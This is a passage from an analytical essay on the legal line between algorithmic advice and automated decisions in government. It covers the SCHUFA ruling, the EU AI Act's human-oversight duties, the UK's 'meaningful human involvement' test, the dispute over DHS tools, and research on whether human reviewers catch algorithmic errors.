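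The calculation assumes that DOGE would have cancelled just as many grants without the rationales, though that might have been harder. A list on which staff had rated hundreds of grants N/A would have given McDonald a better argument for keeping them, and a "yes" with a reason beside it made each cancellation look like the result of a review. But the rationales were often so poor that they gave McDonald something specific to object to, and later gave the court some of its clearest evidence.

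As far as the record shows, Fox never overrode a yes from ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably had little influence on the outcomes. Fox had no reason to override an answer that suited his purpose. In the Swiss job centres, too, agreement was not a reliable sign of influence.

For the same reason, the fact that the Chair followed the Council more than 90% of the time does not show that the Chair had lost discretion. A Chair who agreed with 92 recommendations out of 100 could still refuse the other eight, and the refusal would stand. McDonald also agreed with much of what DOGE proposed, but his objections to particular cancellations in April 2025 had no effect.

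His discretion passed mainly to Fox and Cavanaugh, but a little of it passed to no identifiable person, because Fox left the meaning of "DEI" to a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot's makers had not built it to judge humanities grants, and no official ever wrote down the definition it applied to the history of plastics. In the Dutch student grant system, by contrast, the programmers had to decide what a vague legal term meant.

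## The legal line between advice and decision

The judge in the humanities grants case treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own because an official had adopted them. European data protection law raises the reverse problem because it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Courts sometimes have to decide whether a score was only advice to the person who signed or had already determined the outcome. An automated decision needs a legal basis, and the people it affects can ask for an explanation and a human review. If a signature is enough to make the system's output count as advice, an agency can avoid those duties by adding a person who always signs.

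### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right works as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or when the person has explicitly consented.

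The leading case on the boundary of this ban is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, which concerned credit rather than public services. SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

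The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA had no duty to explain its calculation, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the details. The court therefore asked whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it.

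In December 2023 the Court of Justice answered yes. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The result depends heavily on that factual finding, according to an analysis on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023).

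The judges asked how much the bank's decision depended on the score, which SCHUFA's software had produced without human involvement. They did not examine how carefully a bank employee had later read the application. If they had treated the score as only preparation for the bank's decision, companies could have escaped Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the decision.

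### The same test for a benefits claim

Suppose a benefits agency buys fraud scores from a data company, and officials decide whether to suspend each payment. The table shows invented results for 1,000 claims.

| Fraud score | Claims | Payments suspended | Decisions that match the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Low | 900 | 200 | 700 |
| All | 1,000 | 297 | 797 |

Officials suspend payments to 97 of the 100 claimants with high scores, even though they agree with the score in only about 80% of cases overall. The 97% is the relevant figure because the finding in SCHUFA concerned people whose scores counted against them. An overall rate can hide this kind of reliance, as it could have at ICE, where staff overrode most recommendations to release people but almost none to detain them.

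On these numbers, the data company would probably be making automated decisions itself. The case for this conclusion would be much weaker if officials suspended only half of the high-scoring claims. The Court did not set a percentage at which strong reliance begins.

As with the Polish profiles, high agreement does not prove that the score caused the outcome. The Court did not have to address this because it accepted the German court's account of how banks behave. A benefits agency could try to show from its files that officials had their own reasons, although reasons written after seeing a score would be fairly weak evidence.

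Many agencies calculate their own scores, which makes the comparison with SCHUFA less certain. Part of the Court's reasoning was that the law would leave a gap when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. That concern is weaker when a single agency does both, because the claimant knows whom to ask. But the Court also relied on the score's "determining role" in the outcome, and a score can have that role whoever calculates it.

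A public agency would usually rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The Court of Justice held that such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. Jobseekers in Poland could not appeal against their profiles, so a similar system would now be hard to defend if a court classed the profile as an automated decision. The agency's best defence might be that caseworkers interviewed the jobseekers and chose the answers that the formula scored.

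### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's purpose, regardless of how strongly an official relies on it. It classes some uses as high-risk, including judging eligibility for essential public benefits, prioritising emergency calls, assessing the risk of reoffending and helping to examine asylum applications. Agencies may use AI for these purposes, but people must oversee it.

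A human reviewer therefore does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. A provider (the organisation that develops the system or has it developed) can claim an exemption for a limited task, such as a purely procedural or preparatory one. Software that only sorts claim forms by language might qualify, but no system that profiles people can. The guidelines also treat connected modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, so a provider could not avoid the rules by having one module summarise a claim and another rank it. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

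*Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

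Making officials aware of automation bias is a modest aim, because they can know about it in general and still not recognise it in a particular case. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings that the court in *State v. Loomis* had required and found that they changed people's confidence but not their bail decisions.

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties. Under *Article 26*, it must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also:

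- tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- in the case of a public authority, use only systems that are registered in the EU's database.

An auditor could use the logs to compare the system's outputs with officials' final decisions, which could help show whether oversight works. But neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. A Polish caseworker with four minutes for an interview might have had the training and authority to change a profile but not the time to find out whether it was wrong. A court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but this is not explicit in the text.

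None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys or lifts. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A benefits agency could therefore run an unchanged older system until then without meeting the Act's oversight requirements, though the GDPR already applies to it.

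### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. UK courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling but need not follow it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

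This puts the focus on the official's work. In the benefits example, the 97% suspension rate would raise suspicion but would not settle whether the official was meaningfully involved. They were if they opened each file, checked the declared rent and agreed with the score 97 times, but probably were not if they clicked "accept" 97 times in an hour.

The Act also relaxed the ban, so organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Part 5 of the Act, *Data protection and privacy*, requires them to tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A minister can make regulations specifying whether a particular kind of review counts as meaningful. That could make the test clearer, but it also lets the government decide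 whether its own departments' reviews qualify. Most of the Act's data protection changes were in force by February 2026, according to NI Business Info's guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

Before the Act, the ICO, which also enforces data protection law, had issued guidance on what meaningful review involves. Under that guidance, review must be more than a token gesture. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it with the other available information. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, reported that the ICO planned to publish guidance updated for the new Act in spring 2026. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, likewise advises that review should be timely, meaningful and competent, though this is professional advice rather than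 the regulator's position.

Other duties apply even if an official was meaningfully involved. The barristers' opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools, for instance, relied mainly on a claimant's right to a fair process and the duty to consider all relevant evidence.

### The dispute over US Homeland Security

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include assessing the system's effects on privacy and civil rights, training staff adequately, letting affected people appeal, and giving the public a way to provide feedback. An agency's chief AI officer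 can waive any of these safeguards.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has kept several immigration enforcement tools out of this category. According to Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, DHS acknowledged in its list of AI systems that the tools were presumed to be high-impact under the memorandum. It concluded that they were not high-impact, because staff did not rely fully on the output when making decisions or taking action.

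One of these tools is a surveillance tower near the border, made by the defence company Anduril. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals in camera images, assesses whether the object is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. DHS argues that the AI "merely alerts to the presence" of something it was trained to detect. On this view, the alert starts an inquiry and a human decides what follows. A motion sensor or a resident's phone call could send agents to the same place, and neither would determine whether they arrest anyone. If every alert that prompted an official to look counted as a principal basis for the later decision, the category might cover so many ordinary tools that its safeguards would become routine paperwork.

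Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the software's selection of what they see determines where armed officers go. Even an encounter without an arrest can significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety. She makes a similar complaint about ELITE, an app that ICE uses to map potential deportation targets in an area.

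She also argues that people cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it. That argument is too broad to settle the dispute, because the memorandum covers outputs that are a principal basis for a decision, and a slight influence would not meet that test. Her point about the towers is stronger, because an agent can check an alert before acting but cannot review a person whom the software failed to detect. If agents go to a particular place only because of an alert, the alert is at least a principal basis for sending them there. It is harder to say whether sending them there has a significant enough effect for the memorandum to apply.

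The department's reason, as Froude reports it, does not match the wording of the memorandum. Staff can use an output as "a principal basis" for what they do without relying on it fully, because "a" allows for more than one principal basis. ICE's detention tool had this kind of influence even though supervisors approved every decision. This does not show how the towers or ELITE affect decisions today, but it is a good reason for the department to measure their effect instead of inferring it from the presence of a reviewer.

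Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the department's reasoning would fail for a listed use, because adding a reviewer does not change what the system is for. M-25-21 includes the role of the output in its definition, so an agency can avoid the safeguards by describing that role as small.

### Whether required review works

These rules assume that a competent person with enough authority can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does; emphasising that officials keep their discretion; and requiring meaningful human input, much as the later British Act does.

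Green objects first that people largely cannot do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and let their own biases influence which advice they follow. He also objects that requiring oversight can make matters worse by legitimising a flawed system. Officials and suppliers can point to the reviewer as a reason to adopt the system, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

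He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification and approve or reject it. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the reviewer and let the software decide. His proposal would move the burden of proof from the person harmed by a bad decision to the agency that wants to use the system. It would also be slow and expensive, and an agency would need to test its reviewers in conditions close to their real work.

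An online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), supports part of Green's critique. For a prediction task, 292 participants chose between the recommendations of an algorithm and those of an equally accurate person. Some had to delegate the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the result raised that preference by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, so letting them intervene made the resulting decisions less accurate.

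Review can increase the average error of a set of estimates. Suppose nine of ten estimates are wrong by 2 points and the tenth is wrong by 30, for an average error of 4.8. A reviewer who changes three of the good estimates, making each wrong by 5, and leaves the bad one alone raises the average error to 5.7. If the reviewer had left the nine good estimates alone and reduced the large error to 10, the average would have fallen to 2.8.

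Sele and Chugunova's participants were not officials working on their own cases, so the result does not show that every reviewer will fail. Review is more likely to work when the reviewer has information that the system lacks or can check the information the system used, as child welfare workers in Allegheny County could.

Professional experience alone may not be enough. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. One version of the system was discriminatory, and the other was programmed to be fair.

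The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender when the advice came from the fair version, though their own biases still affected what they decided. In this setting, correcting the system reduced discrimination more than relying on a person to notice the problem.

In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override the system, but an employee with that power may have no instruction to use it against discrimination, or may expect the employer to prefer a different result. The experiment cannot predict how often public officials would follow discriminatory advice, because their duties differ from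 those of bank staff, and the Dutch civil servants in the school board experiment did not treat the Moroccan-Dutch teacher more harshly. It does show that an agency should test whether its trained employees follow such advice before counting them as a safeguard.

### What Canada's AI register leaves out

Applying these legal tests requires knowing how review happens in practice, and public registers of AI systems are one place to look. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in it. They counted features such as who built each system and who uses it, and coded the descriptions for references to data, staff training, uncertainty and human discretion.

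The register covers systems at 42 of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies. About 44% of the systems were still in development, and 39% were in use. The researchers classed 86% as internal tools for efficiency, but such tools can still considerably affect decisions about the public. One system highlights "essential details" for officers who assess employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Another uses 28 banks of personal information to help the border agency flag high-risk travellers and goods. An officer still makes the decision, but the software has already drawn attention to some facts or people and away from others.

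Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the outputs or recognise failures. Many mention new workflows without describing how officials hand over or review cases. Some call a system a pilot or an experiment, while others emphasise its accuracy and reliability or do not mention uncertainty. For example, the entry for software that verifies identity documents says the software works automatically "when certain criteria are met", although poor images and new kinds of fraud can cause errors. Das and colleagues argue that such entries leave uncertain cases to officials without acknowledging that work.

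Training or review may exist even where the register does not describe it, and the researchers studied only the register. One of them did the first round of coding, then the others discussed and refined it. They did not calculate how consistently separate coders would have classified the entries. Canada also requires agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems, and these assessments may contain details that the register omits.

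Even so, the omissions matter for an argument like the one that succeeded in SCHUFA. The Court could classify the credit score as a decision because it had a finding about what banks did with low scores. A Canadian traveller or employer who suspected that officers almost always followed a system would need similar evidence. The register has fields for a system's name, purpose, users, developer, data sources and results, but none for how often officials depart from the system's output or how long they spend checking it.
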